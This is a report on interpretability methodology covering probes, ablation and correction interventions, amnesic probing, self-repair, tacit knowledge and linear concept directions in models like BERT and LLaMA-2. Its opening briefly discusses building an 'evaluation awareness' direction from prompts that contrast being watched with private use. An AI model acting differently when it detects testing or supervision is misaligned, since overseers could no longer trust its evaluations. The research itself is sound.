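Python's grammar defines a *for* loop, so Wilam doesn't need the prompts to define the target, but the scores still depend on which loops the prompts contain. However well anyone understands the concept, the score measures the average response over the chosen population of prompts. Declaring that population makes clear what the score measures, but doesn't show that the population was the right one.

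Being tested has no equivalent of a grammar to settle which cases count. Noël's prompts about live supervision and a private chat differ in whether anyone is watching, while the prompts about supervision and a half-finished job also differ in how much work has already been done. Either contrast could be part of what we mean by a test, but people may also supervise an ordinary job or test a model in secret. If a researcher calls the resulting direction "evaluation awareness" and has no other way to check that label, the prompts become an operational definition. On Bridgman's view that different operations define different concepts, there are then up to 36 concepts, and studies that use different prompts cannot contradict each other.

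Most researchers don't intend their prompts to define the concept. They treat them as examples that pick it out, as Kripke's description of heat picks out heat without defining it, and they would accept that badly chosen examples can lead to the wrong direction. This is a reasonable way to begin only if they can say what would make a choice bad. Someone who objects that being watched isn't the same as being tested already has some idea of a test that doesn't come from the prompts, and can use it to write a pair of prompts that holds supervision constant. If nobody makes such an objection, researchers won't notice that the prompts are serving as a definition, because a single pair will always yield a direction and a repeat with the same pair will confirm it.

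Stimuli can hide a concept as well as confuse it with another.

### Why a failed probe shows less

Researchers often identify what a neuron detects by collecting the images that activate it most. This method fails for neurons that respond to the absence of something, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied in *What is Missing?*. *What is Missing?* defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron can be formed by a positive connection to one feature and a negative connection to another.

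Suppose a neuron computes max(0, *c* − *l*), where *c* is 1 if the picture shows features of a Border Collie and *l* is 1 if it shows features of a Leonberger, another breed of dog. The neuron outputs 1 for a Border Collie alone and 0 for everything else. The images that activate it most all show Border Collies, so a researcher looking at them would call it a Border Collie detector and never learn about the Leonbergers. A probe trained on this neuron to distinguish Leonbergers from cars would also fail, because the neuron outputs 0 for both. The probe would succeed if the data included Border Collies with and without a Leonberger beside them, because the Leonberger would then lower the neuron's output from 1 to 0, and a linear classifier could detect this with a negative weight.

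Hesse and colleagues found this pattern in real image classifiers. For each channel (a group of units that apply the same filter across the image) in the last main layer of one network, they took the 100 images that activated it most. The average activation was 2.98. It fell to 2.68 when they pasted a random patch into a corner, and to 0.94 when they pasted in the kind of patch that activated the channel least, so the larger drop was not only due to disrupting the image. In several channels of another network, the suppressing patches came from dog breeds similar to the one the channel helped to recognise. These are selected examples, but they make sense because telling similar breeds apart depends partly on ruling out the alternatives.

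A problem can look solved when a test overlooks what a network infers from a feature's absence. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of skin lesions in which every harmless lesion had a coloured patch beside it, and the classifier learned to rely on the patch. They then applied a standard remedy that penalises the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is harmless. The patch's share of the measured evidence fell from 40% to 8%. But when they put patches beside malignant lesions, the classifier identified only 17% of them as malignant, apparently because it still used the lack of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Penalising that as well raised the figure to 43%.

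Probes on a whole layer can fail for more ordinary reasons. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, list three explanations for a negative result: the activations lack the information, the probe is too weak to extract it, or the sample is too small to reveal it. They illustrate the gap between information and decodability with a quantity *M*, equally likely to be positive or negative, and an activation equal to *M*². The activation determines the size of *M* but not its sign. If the probe must output a single number and is scored by squared error, its best output is always 0, just as it would be if the activation carried no information about *M*. A sufficiently flexible probe that output probabilities could do better by dividing them between the two possible values, so whether the information is decodable depends on the kind of output the probe must give.

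The inequality *I*(*Z*;*h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − loss has the same asymmetry. A low loss guarantees a minimum amount of information, but a high loss sets no maximum. To learn from a failed probe, a researcher has to show that it would have succeeded if the information had been there. Su and Zhang tried this with a benchmark for recognising the intentions of drones from video. Their best probe's predictions of how fast a drone was approaching or receding correlated only 0.08 with the true values, but they calculated that, with so few independent flights, the method could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more. They checked this by planting artificial signals of known strength in the activations. The method found signals aligned with the directions it relied on, at about the predicted rate, and missed signals at right angles to them.

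## Interventions that test for use and for error

Even a perfect probe can't show how later layers use an activation, so researchers also change activations and observe the effect on the output. Harding tries to specify what such a change must do to count as evidence that the network represents something.

### Harding's building blocks

Harding divides a network at one layer. The layers up to that point turn an input into an activation, and the layers after it, which she calls the downstream system, turn the activation into an output. She also specifies a task, which is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Her criteria for saying that the activations represent a property are Information, Use and Misrepresentation. The activations must bear information about the property, which she tests by looking for a successful probe. The network must use that information to perform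 the task. And it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property.

She calls these conditions "important building blocks in a theory of representation" and doesn't present them as necessary and sufficient, although she allows in a footnote that researchers could in practice treat them as a rough definition. She expects different theories to develop them differently. In her "operationalisation first" approach, she takes conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and works out how to test for them, without choosing among the theories behind them.

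Harding hopes that both teleosemantic and conceptual-role theorists can use the result. It suits role theorists well, because her interventions measure how an activation affects later computation. It fits historical theories less well, because they allow the garden network and its accidental duplicate to represent different things, although no intervention could tell the two apart. A teleosemanticist can build the difference into the test by saying that only the trained network has captioning as its task, but this settles the question by theory before the test begins.

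The foxes in dim light are another difficult case. As Harding acknowledges, some teleosemantic theorists usually deny that a state misrepresents anything when the surroundings are to blame, and poor light seems a natural example. Under her test, however, the state would count as a misrepresentation if correcting it improved the caption. Her third criterion is also incompatible with a simple informational account, which leaves no room for error. So the framework is neutral between a fair number of accounts in ordinary cases, but not in some of the cases where they disagree.

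### Changing one property and leaving the rest alone

If a network uses information about a property, reducing that information should make its output worse. Harding measures the information in a single activation by how certain a probe's prediction is. If a probe gives a word a 90% chance of being a verb and a 10% chance of being a noun, the entropy of its prediction is 0.47 bits. At 60% and 40%, the entropy would be 0.97 bits, so the activation would carry less information relative to this probe. The measure doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right.

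Let *a* be an intervention that turns the activation *h* into *a*(*h*). It meets the ablate condition for a property *Z* if every successful and plausible probe *g*<sub>Z</sub> becomes less certain:

*H*(*g*<sub>Z</sub>(*a*(*h*))) > *H*(*g*<sub>Z</sub>(*h*)).

It meets the control condition for another property *Y* if every successful and plausible probe for *Y* gives nearly the same prediction as before. In terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this means that

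*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*g*<sub>Y</sub>(*h*) ‖ *g*<sub>Y</sub>(*a*(*h*))) ≈ 0.

An ablate intervention must meet the ablate condition for the target and the control condition for every other property. Nobody can train a probe for every property, so in practice a researcher controls for the properties that might explain the output. If no intervention can change one property without changing another, Harding thinks there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

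The network uses the information on a given input if ablating that information makes the output worse "in an expected way". Suppose that a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If an activation carries the information that the subject is singular to later layers, ablating this information should move both probabilities towards 50%. If the model instead switched to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, the output might be worse, but the model would still be treating the subject as singular. The intervention would have disturbed something else, probably tense.

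To test for error, Harding replaces removal with a change of value. An intervention meets the modify condition for a chosen set of label probabilities *q* if it moves every successful and plausible probe closer to *q*:

*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*q* ‖ *g*<sub>Z</sub>(*a*(*h*))) < *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*q* ‖ *g*<sub>Z</sub>(*h*)).

A modify intervention does this and also meets the control condition. Harding calls it a correct intervention ("correct" is a verb here) when *q* gives the true label. The activation misrepresents the property if a correct intervention improves the output in an expected way.

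### Which probes are plausible

Harding's definitions use a set of plausible probes because nobody can see directly how the later layers decode information such as part of speech. If she required only one probe to become less certain, an intervention might meet that requirement while leaving intact whatever the later layers rely on. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the information.

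No alteration to an activation would make every possible probe less certain. Two probes can agree on all the activations that ordinary sentences produce and disagree completely about an altered one, so some probe that had passed every earlier test would still be certain of its answer. The requirement therefore has to cover a smaller set of probes, and the natural way to limit the set is to keep only those that resemble the downstream system.

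Harding suggests two provisional limits on the set of probes: admitting only linear probes, and excluding a probe if a smaller one of the same kind does at least as well. A linear probe is clearly appropriate when everything after the activation is linear. At earlier layers, where the later computation is highly nonlinear, choosing linear probes amounts to a hypothesis about how the network works. Harding regards which probes belong in the set as an open problem, so a test for use begins with an assumption about how the network would use the information.

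### "Waltzes"

Harding's main example concerns BERT, an older Google language model that fills in missing words. She imagines that researchers have tuned BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and that it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". Someone suggests that BERT has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb.

Suppose a probe on one of BERT's activations gives "waltzes" a 90% chance of being a verb and a 10% chance of being a noun. The true label is "noun" with certainty, so the divergence from the truth is −log₂ 0.1, or 3.32 bits. An intervention that raised the probe's probability of "noun" to 80% would reduce the divergence to 0.32 bits. The intervention would be correct if the outputs of the other plausible probes moved the same way and those of probes for properties such as tense barely changed. If BERT then gave the sentence a higher chance of being grammatical,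 the activation had misrepresented "waltzes". If BERT's answer stayed the same, the explanation would fail for this activation, though it might still hold at another layer.

One way to make such a change is to calculate which small adjustments to the activation would most reduce the probe's error, apply them, and repeat. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, developed this method with techniques that other researchers had used to fool image classifiers. Harding proposes adding a penalty for changing what other probes predict:

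loss = *L*(*p*<sub>Z</sub>, *g*<sub>Z</sub>(*h*)) + Σ<sub>Y</sub> *λ*<sub>Y</sub> *L*(*g*<sub>Y</sub>(*h*₀), *g*<sub>Y</sub>(*h*)).

Here *L* is cross-entropy, *p*<sub>Z</sub> is the true label, *h*₀ is the original activation, and *λ*<sub>Y</sub> is the weight on preserving property *Y*.

Copying in the activation from a similar sentence, such as "John danced minuets across the room", would be simpler. Harding objects that this corrects the error only if BERT represents "minuets" correctly, which is the kind of thing the researcher is trying to establish.

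When the probe predicts "verb" and the label is "noun", the error may be in the probe or in BERT. If it is in the probe, the later layers may already be treating "waltzes" as a noun, and BERT may have rejected the sentence for another reason. Other plausible probes should then often disagree with this one, and editing the activation so that this probe predicts "noun" should do little to correct BERT's output. If the error is in BERT, the plausible probes should agree on "verb", and correcting the activation should improve BERT's output.

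There may also be no error, because BERT may have a different concept. "Waltzes" can be a verb, as in "she waltzes", and the state might represent "can be a verb" instead of "is a verb here". The correct intervention doesn't distinguish these possibilities, since BERT might also accept the sentence if its later layers received the information that "waltzes" can never be a verb. A sentence such as "The waltzes were long" would provide more useful evidence. If the same probe still classified "waltzes" as a verb and BERT accepted the sentence anyway, the later layers would presumably be combining the state with its context, as expected if the state meant "can be a verb". If BERT rejected sentences wherever the state appeared on a noun, it would be treating those nouns as verbs, and misrepresentation would be the better description.

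We could always invent a category under which BERT never errs, such as "verb, or noun in a sentence that BERT rejects". This is the disjunction problem again. Evidence about use helps because a proposed category then has to explain both when the state occurs and what the later layers do with it. The invented category doesn't explain why BERT rejects those sentences.

Davies and colleagues compare a model with an explicit causal graph of its task. When a model completes "orangutans are …", for example, the larger categories orangutans belong to should affect its output, but whether the noun is singular or plural should not. Their competence score is the average similarity between the model's outputs and the graph's predictions when researchers intervene on such properties. They use a single graph as the standard of good performance, so a low score could mean either that a model performs the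 task badly or that it uses a different concept. One could instead write one graph for "is a verb here" and another for "can be a verb" and see which better predicts BERT's outputs.

### Amnesic probing

Researchers were removing information from activations before Harding wrote. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's activations, then deleted the directions it relied on. They repeated this on what was left, a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), until a new classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. In the experiment below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and before any removal it was right 94% of the time.

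| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76% | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 90% | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Named entity | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 94% | 94% |

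Probes identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but BERT predicted words just as well without this information. Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage from removing it. A correlation across only six properties is weak evidence by itself, but phrase boundaries are a clear case of decodable information that this part of BERT doesn't need for this task. Earlier layers may have used it, since removing phrase boundaries did the most harm in the middle layers when BERT had to predict hidden words.

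Removing information about the 12 parts of speech also hurt BERT most where one would expect. When BERT had to predict hidden words, its accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Grammar often shows that a hidden word must be a conjunction, which leaves only a handful of candidates, while knowing that a word is a noun leaves thousands. BERT also began to predict nouns and verbs in place of these small words, such as "rotate" instead of "and". This pattern is close to what Harding means by getting worse in an expected way.

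The sizes of the effects are less trustworthy. Removing grammatical dependency took away 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which left little other information. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments, comparing INLP with mean projection. Mean projection removes only one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others.

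| Property | INLP | Random, same number as INLP | Mean projection | Random, same number as mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 9% | 5% | 79% | 94% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 15% | 5% | 65% | 94% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73% | 90% | 87% | 94% |

For two of the three properties, deleting random directions did more damage than INLP, so the INLP results for those two are not evidence that BERT uses them. Removing a property with mean projection always did more damage than the random control. LEACE, a related method that provably removes all linear information about a property, gave a similar pattern. BERT does seem to use part of speech, but much of the original collapse came from destroying other information.

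Linear removal can also leave too much information behind. Elazar and colleagues linearly removed information about part of speech (12 categories) from one of BERT's first seven layers at a time, with the word unmasked. Whichever layer they chose, probes on later layers came within 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy. The later layers had probably reconstructed the property from nonlinear traces. If so, a set of only linear probes was too narrow by Harding's standard.

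Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of failure with a separate set of probes. They scored each intervention from 0 to 1 on completeness, which is how fully it makes the intended change to the target, and on selectivity, which is how little it changes another property. They tried to change whether BERT's final layer encoded a sentence's subject as singular or plural. INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers to push the activation towards the opposite value, scored 1.00 and 0.72.

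Canby and colleagues think removal does badly because it has no natural counterpart. One can replace "boy" with "boys", but no English sentence has a subject without number. If so, the probes that scored the interventions were not trained on anything like the activations that removal creates, and some of INLP's low score may be due to errors in the probes. Harding's ablate condition is easier to meet than their standard, since it requires only that the probes become less certain. Still, these results favour her modify and correct interventions over ablation as evidence.

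No method was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear interventions did best in layers 1 to 9, while AlterRep, which is linear, did best in layers 10 to 12. This is some evidence that linear probes are plausible stand-ins for the downstream system near BERT's output but not in earlier layers. The evidence comes from one small model and one grammatical task, and the test measured selectivity on only one other property, the number of a nearby noun.

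### Right answers by the wrong route

An intervention may have the expected effect without revealing how the network normally works. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that many standard methods produce activations unlike any that arise from ordinary inputs. They constructed examples in which such an activation triggers a normally inactive pathway, which produces the answer the researcher predicted.

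Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this danger by planting silent pathways in four language models. In one task, a model continued "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The pathways did nothing on any of the ordinary prompts. When an intervention changed the answer, Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to check whether the change remained. They trained a search procedure to find a direction that would change the answer. In the models where individual units showed the pathways' activity, the pathways caused most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the procedure's successes. Two common measures of how unusual an altered activation looks did worse than chance at identifying these false successes.

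False successes seem rarer in ordinary models than in these rigged ones. Liu and Chen's detector limits each later unit to the range it shows in normal runs and measures how much of the decision disappears. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. This is mildly reassuring about the sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues fitted in Pythia with a similar search. But in an unmodified Qwen model, about 30% of successes on one task relied on such activity when Liu and Chen kept the search away from the most natural directions. The detector is also unreliable when every unit stays within its normal range but the combination is abnormal.

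### Causal relevance and causal role

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance from its causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs, and the same change in behaviour can be compatible with several operations.

Experiments on zebra finches illustrate this. Temporarily silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the song recovers. The sudden silencing apparently also disrupts other circuits that receive signals from the region, so its effect exaggerates the region's contribution.

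In language models the error can go the other way. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from one token to another. Each head adds its output to the running total, so they could calculate how much it directly raises the score of the correct next token. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. Suppose that a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score but the score falls by only 0.2 when they replace it. Later components have made up the difference:

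self-repair = change in score − change in direct contribution = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several sizes and families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and it sometimes overcompensated, so the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of it came from a routine step that rescales the running total. Removing a head whose output points in the same direction as that of the other components makes the total smaller, and the rescaling then amplifies what remains.

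Self-repair can make a component's role look different from what it is. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines sentences in which GPT-2 Small has to supply one of two names. Three heads copy the right name towards the output, and some later heads lower the scores of names that earlier heads have copied. When the three copying heads are removed, the later heads have less to lower, which partly makes up for the loss. Two of these later heads account for 39% of the self-repair. From this experiment alone, we might call them backups for the copying heads, although they normally counteract those heads.

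Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a component supposedly performs, then working out what else an intervention should change if the component does perform it. If a state in BERT carries the part of speech of "waltzes" to later layers, changing the state from "verb" to "noun" should make BERT accept "John danced waltzes across the room" and reject "John waltzes badly". If BERT became more likely to accept both, the intervention would affect its verdicts, but probably by making it more likely to accept ungrammatical sentences in general.

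### Is use part of what representation is?

Hu and colleagues distinguish information that a state merely represents from information that the network uses. They treat decodability as evidence that a state represents information, and require another test to establish that the network uses it. Harding instead treats use as one component of representation. The difference is partly one of vocabulary, since what Hu and colleagues call "represented" is close to what this report calls "decodable".

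There are good reasons to side with Harding about representation in the stronger sense. Carrying information isn't enough, as ELMo's random tags showed, and downstream use helps explain how a state can be mistaken. In Harding's account, an incorrect representation leads the downstream system to process the input as if it had a property it lacks. If no later layer responded to the state over "waltzes", it's hard to see what would make that state a mistake about a noun.

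A network can use information even if ablating it doesn't change the output, just as a hospital with a backup generator uses electricity from the grid even though its lights stay on when the grid fails. If later components fully compensated for a missing state, the output would stay the same and Harding's test would find no use, although the network had relied on the state in every ordinary run. Harding recognises that backup mechanisms can hide an effect, and suggests checking each later layer instead of only the output. This suggestion makes sense only if the intervention is evidence of use rather than its definition.

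Her test also measures use on only one task and one input. The phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer may be left over from computation in earlier layers, or they may be useful for something other than predicting words. A role theorist who found that no later computation responded to them would deny that the last layer represents phrase boundaries. A teleosemanticist might say that it does represent them if training had kept the state because it helped with another task. More ablations on word prediction wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about which kind of use makes a state a representation.

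### Tacit knowledge

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies (not the Davies of *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*) published an account of which causal structure counts as tacit knowledge of a rule. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies it to language models. Tacit knowledge of a rule lies between having the rule written in a database and merely behaving as if one followed it. A network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs might conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, and its behaviour on those pictures would not reveal which rule, if either, guided it.

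Budding explains Davies's three requirements with a toy network that answers "Paris" or "Berlin" to questions about tourist attractions. First, the inputs and outputs must have meanings. Second, a single mechanism, or "causal common factor", must lead from all the questions about the Eiffel Tower to "Paris", and another from all the questions about the Brandenburg Gate to "Berlin". Third, the questions about the Eiffel Tower must share some physical property inside the network that engages the right mechanism.

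A network that had memorised each question separately could give the same answers without having this knowledge. Researchers can tell the two kinds of network apart by intervening. Changing the common factor would alter every answer about the Eiffel Tower, while changing one memorised connection would alter only one answer. The intervention is just a test. The common mechanism makes it true that the network has tacit knowledge, and that mechanism would be there even if nobody intervened.

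Davies's account of tacit knowledge requires more than Harding's criterion of Use. Suppose a network had ten separate mechanisms, one for each usual way of asking where the Eiffel Tower is. A probe trained on all ten could predict "Paris" for new questions, and ablating the information would spoil each answer, so the network would use the information in Harding's sense. On Davies's account, it would have at most ten narrow pieces of tacit knowledge instead of one general piece, because the answers have no common factor behind them. The account also requires less in one respect. Budding, following Davies, doesn't require the common factor itself to have a meaning, so a network could tacitly know where the Eiffel Tower is without any internal state that represents the fact.

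Davies denied that neural networks of the kind he was discussing could have tacit knowledge. The activation pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the inputs share no single property that could engage a common mechanism. Budding replies that language models place inputs with similar meanings close together in activation space, and that this closeness can serve in place of a shared property. But closeness doesn't guarantee that two inputs engage the same mechanism, so the reply depends on showing that they do.

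Budding's main evidence is an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited the weights in one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as one would expect if they had altered a common factor. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits at other layers worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model had stored the original fact. It also doesn't quite show that a common mechanism produced the original answer, because Meng and colleagues wrote in a new association optimised to produce "Rome", and this could override ten separate routes to "Paris" as easily as one.

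## Tests derived from a theory of concepts

Budding started from an account of tacit knowledge and therefore knew in advance what an experiment on a language model would have to show. Researchers more often find a method that works and then ask what it detects. If they start from a theory of concepts instead, they know before the experiment what a failure would count against.

### Fodor's conditions as unit tests

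In *Concepts* (1998), Fodor set five conditions that concepts must meet to explain human thought. Concepts are particular things in the mind that act as causes and effects there. They apply to things in the world. They are parts of thoughts and of other concepts, and a complex thought gets its content from the contents of its parts. People learn many of them. Concepts are also public, so two people who share one have instances of the same type.

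Charles Lovering and Ellie Pavlick turned four of these conditions into tests in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*. They left out learning because hardly anyone doubts that networks learn. In programming, a unit test is a small automatic check that part of a program meets its specification, and here the specification comes from Fodor.

Lovering and Pavlick tested five image networks on naming images from 18 invented classes. Each class combines one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two outlines (clean or fuzzy). A "dax", for example, consists of ovals with clean outlines in a horizontal layout. Three of the networks were pretrained on large collections of pictures, and two were trained from scratch on the invented classes. One linear classifier predicted an image's class from the network's activation,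 and others detected its layout, shape and outline. To remove a property, Lovering and Pavlick used INLP, which Elazar and colleagues had applied to BERT.

| Fodor's condition | What a system must do to pass | Result for the five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts apply to things in the world, and people share them | Name images correctly, including pairs that differ in only one property | About 98% correct |
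| Concepts are parts of thoughts and of one another | Let a single classifier detect a property such as "vertical" in combinations that are new to it | About 75% correct after the narrowest training, and better after broader training |
| Concepts are parts of thoughts and of one another | Lose one property, such as layout, and keep the others | Largely passed |
| Concepts act as causes | Stop using a property to name images once it has gone | All five failed |

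The naming test measures only how well a network sorts images, which is not enough to meet Fodor's condition. Lovering and Pavlick rely on the causal test to fill this gap. If a network's answers track the world, and its internal concepts produce those answers, then the internal concepts must track the world too. But all five networks failed the causal test, so a naming score of 98% is weaker evidence that they meet Fodor's condition than it seems.

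In the causal test, a network stripped of information about layout should no longer distinguish a dax from a "slup", which differs only in layout. All five networks still did so far more often than chance, even though the classifier for layout had dropped to about chance. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may hold a separate symbol for the whole combination and use it to name the image. They looked for signs that earlier layers build the whole from its parts. The parts did become detectable first, and the overall error rates for the parts and the whole roughly matched, but in most of the networks the errors occurred on different images until the last layer.

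The removal may also have been incomplete. Lovering and Pavlick report results after deleting only the most prominent direction for each property. Deleting more directions made the networks worse on every property, including those that should have been unaffected. The classifier that names images is linear, so if it could still tell layouts apart, some linear information about layout must have remained. Harding requires every plausible probe to become less certain, and by that standard the information about layout was never properly removed. Lovering and Pavlick accept that their tests apply to a whole system, including the tools used to examine it, and that the same network might pass with a better tool. The failure therefore counts against the combination of Fodor's causal condition and this removal method.

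They call the tests "necessary but alone insufficient" for meeting Fodor's criteria. One reason is that the properties of a dax combine only by "and", so their order doesn't matter. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same parts but different meanings, and a network could pass all four tests without being able to represent who loves whom.

The claim that passing these tests is necessary for having a concept also needs a qualification. When 150 people learned the classes from three examples each, the majority answer was right only 63% of the time, partly because the fuzzy outlines were hard to see, though these people presumably had the concept of a fuzzy outline. Lovering and Pavlick avoid the problem by comparing networks with an idealised human who has perfect eyesight.

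### Concepts as pairs of words

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a concept in a way that is easier to apply to a language model, as a factor that one can change in the output while leaving everything else alone. The hypothesis in the title is that networks represent concepts as directions. The paper specifies each concept with pairs of words. "King" and "queen" differ in gender and, ideally, in nothing else, and so do the French "roi" and "reine". Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently of each other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because all four combinations exist.

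The last layer of a language model turns a context *x* into a list of numbers *λ*(*x*), and the model has another list *γ*(*y*) for each word *y* it might produce. The probability of the word is

P(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp(*λ*(*x*) · *γ*(*y*)),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Gender has a linear representation if *γ*(queen) − *γ*(king), *γ*(woman) − *γ*(man) and all the other differences point the same way. Call that direction *g*. The link to probing then takes one line of algebra:

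log [P(queen) / P(king)] = *λ* · (*γ*(queen) − *γ*(king)) = *α* (*λ* · *g*),

where *α* is a positive number that depends on the pair. So *g* is a probe that measures, in any context, how far the model favours the female word. If French texts were mostly about men, a trained probe for gender might pick up the language as well, but *g* would not, because it comes from pairs in which only gender changes.

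Steering needs a direction *s* that changes gender when added to the context, without changing anything separable from gender. If *f* is the direction from English to French, *s* must satisfy *s* · *g* > 0 and *s* · *f* = 0. Park and colleagues prove that adding such an *s* raises the probability of "queen" relative to "king" and does not change the probability of "roi" relative to "king".

A model with four words and two dimensions shows why *s* and *g* can differ. Let the word vectors be

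- king = (0, 0)
- queen = (1, 0)
- roi = (1, 1)
- reine = (2, 1).

Moving from either male word to its female partner adds (1, 0), so *g* = (1, 0). Moving from English to French adds (1, 1), so *f* = (1, 1). Suppose the context is *λ* = (−1, −2). Then *λ* · *g* = −1, so the probability of a female word is e<sup>−1</sup> / (1 + e<sup>−1</sup>), or 27%. Likewise, *λ* · *f* = −3, so the probability of a French word is 5%.

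Adding 2*g*, twice the probe direction, to get more female words also makes the output more French, because *g* · *f* = 1. Adding *s* = (1, −1) produces more female words without making the output more French, since *s* · *g* = 1 and *s* · *f* = 0.

| Context | Probability of a female word | Probability of a French word |
|---|---|---|
| Original, (−1, −2) | 27% | 5% |
| After adding 2*g*, (1, −2) | 73% | 27% |
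| After adding 2*s*, (1, −4) | 73% | 5% |

The causal inner product is a way of finding *s* from *g*. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines which vectors are at right angles. Training does not determine one, because stretching the space of words and making a compensating change to the contexts changes the angles between words but leaves every probability the same. Park and colleagues therefore choose a rule under which separable concepts are at right angles. They estimate it by taking *M*, the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the word vectors, and multiplying *u* and *v* as *u*<sup>T</sup>*Mv*. For the four words above, *M* has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). This gives *g*<sup>T</sup>*Mf* = 0, as required, and *Mg* = (4, −4), which points in the same direction as *s*. Word pairs are then enough for both measuring and steering, without the need to find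 two contexts that differ only in gender.

The estimate works exactly here because the vocabulary is balanced. It assumes that the gender of a randomly chosen word is independent of its language. If the vocabulary had many more French words for men than for women, *Mg* would generally change the language too. Several other inner products also put separable concepts at right angles, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing among them.

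*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length. They change differently when the coordinates of the activation space change. Treating one as the other requires an inner product, which researchers often assume without saying so.

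### What the pairs showed

Park and colleagues tested their definition on 27 concepts in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, using between 4 and 63 word pairs for each. For 26 of them, the difference within each pair aligned with the average of the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The direction from French to Spanish also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the gender direction did not. After "Long live the", the model's most probable next word was "king". Adding a large enough multiple of the gender steering vector changed it to "queen", and with larger multiples "king" dropped out of the top five.

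The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, as in "bus" and "seats". This result counts against the claim that all such pairs share a direction in LLaMA-2's word vectors. But a bus also has wheels and doors, and it is doubtful that going from a thing to one of its parts changes only one factor. The result may mean that the model does not represent the relation linearly, or that the relation is not a concept under the definition.

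The results about right angles are harder to interpret. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online critique, argues that the same patterns appear practically everywhere, including where they should not. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even random directions are nearly at right angles. Park and colleagues did find overlap between some related concepts, such as English to French and French to German, but some overlap is expected because both involve French words.

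Comparing their inner product with the ordinary one provides better evidence for it. In LLaMA-2 the ordinary one also worked fairly well, but in a Gemma model only theirs reflected the meanings of the concepts. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) similarly reports that when a method broke word vectors down into features without the correction for covariance, the features had no coherent meaning.

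The theorems apply only to the last layer, where the activation directly determines the probabilities of words. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. A researcher who steers a model at a middle layer therefore can't cite the theorems to justify it.

### Days of the week

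The original definition also covers only concepts with two values. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended it to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal.

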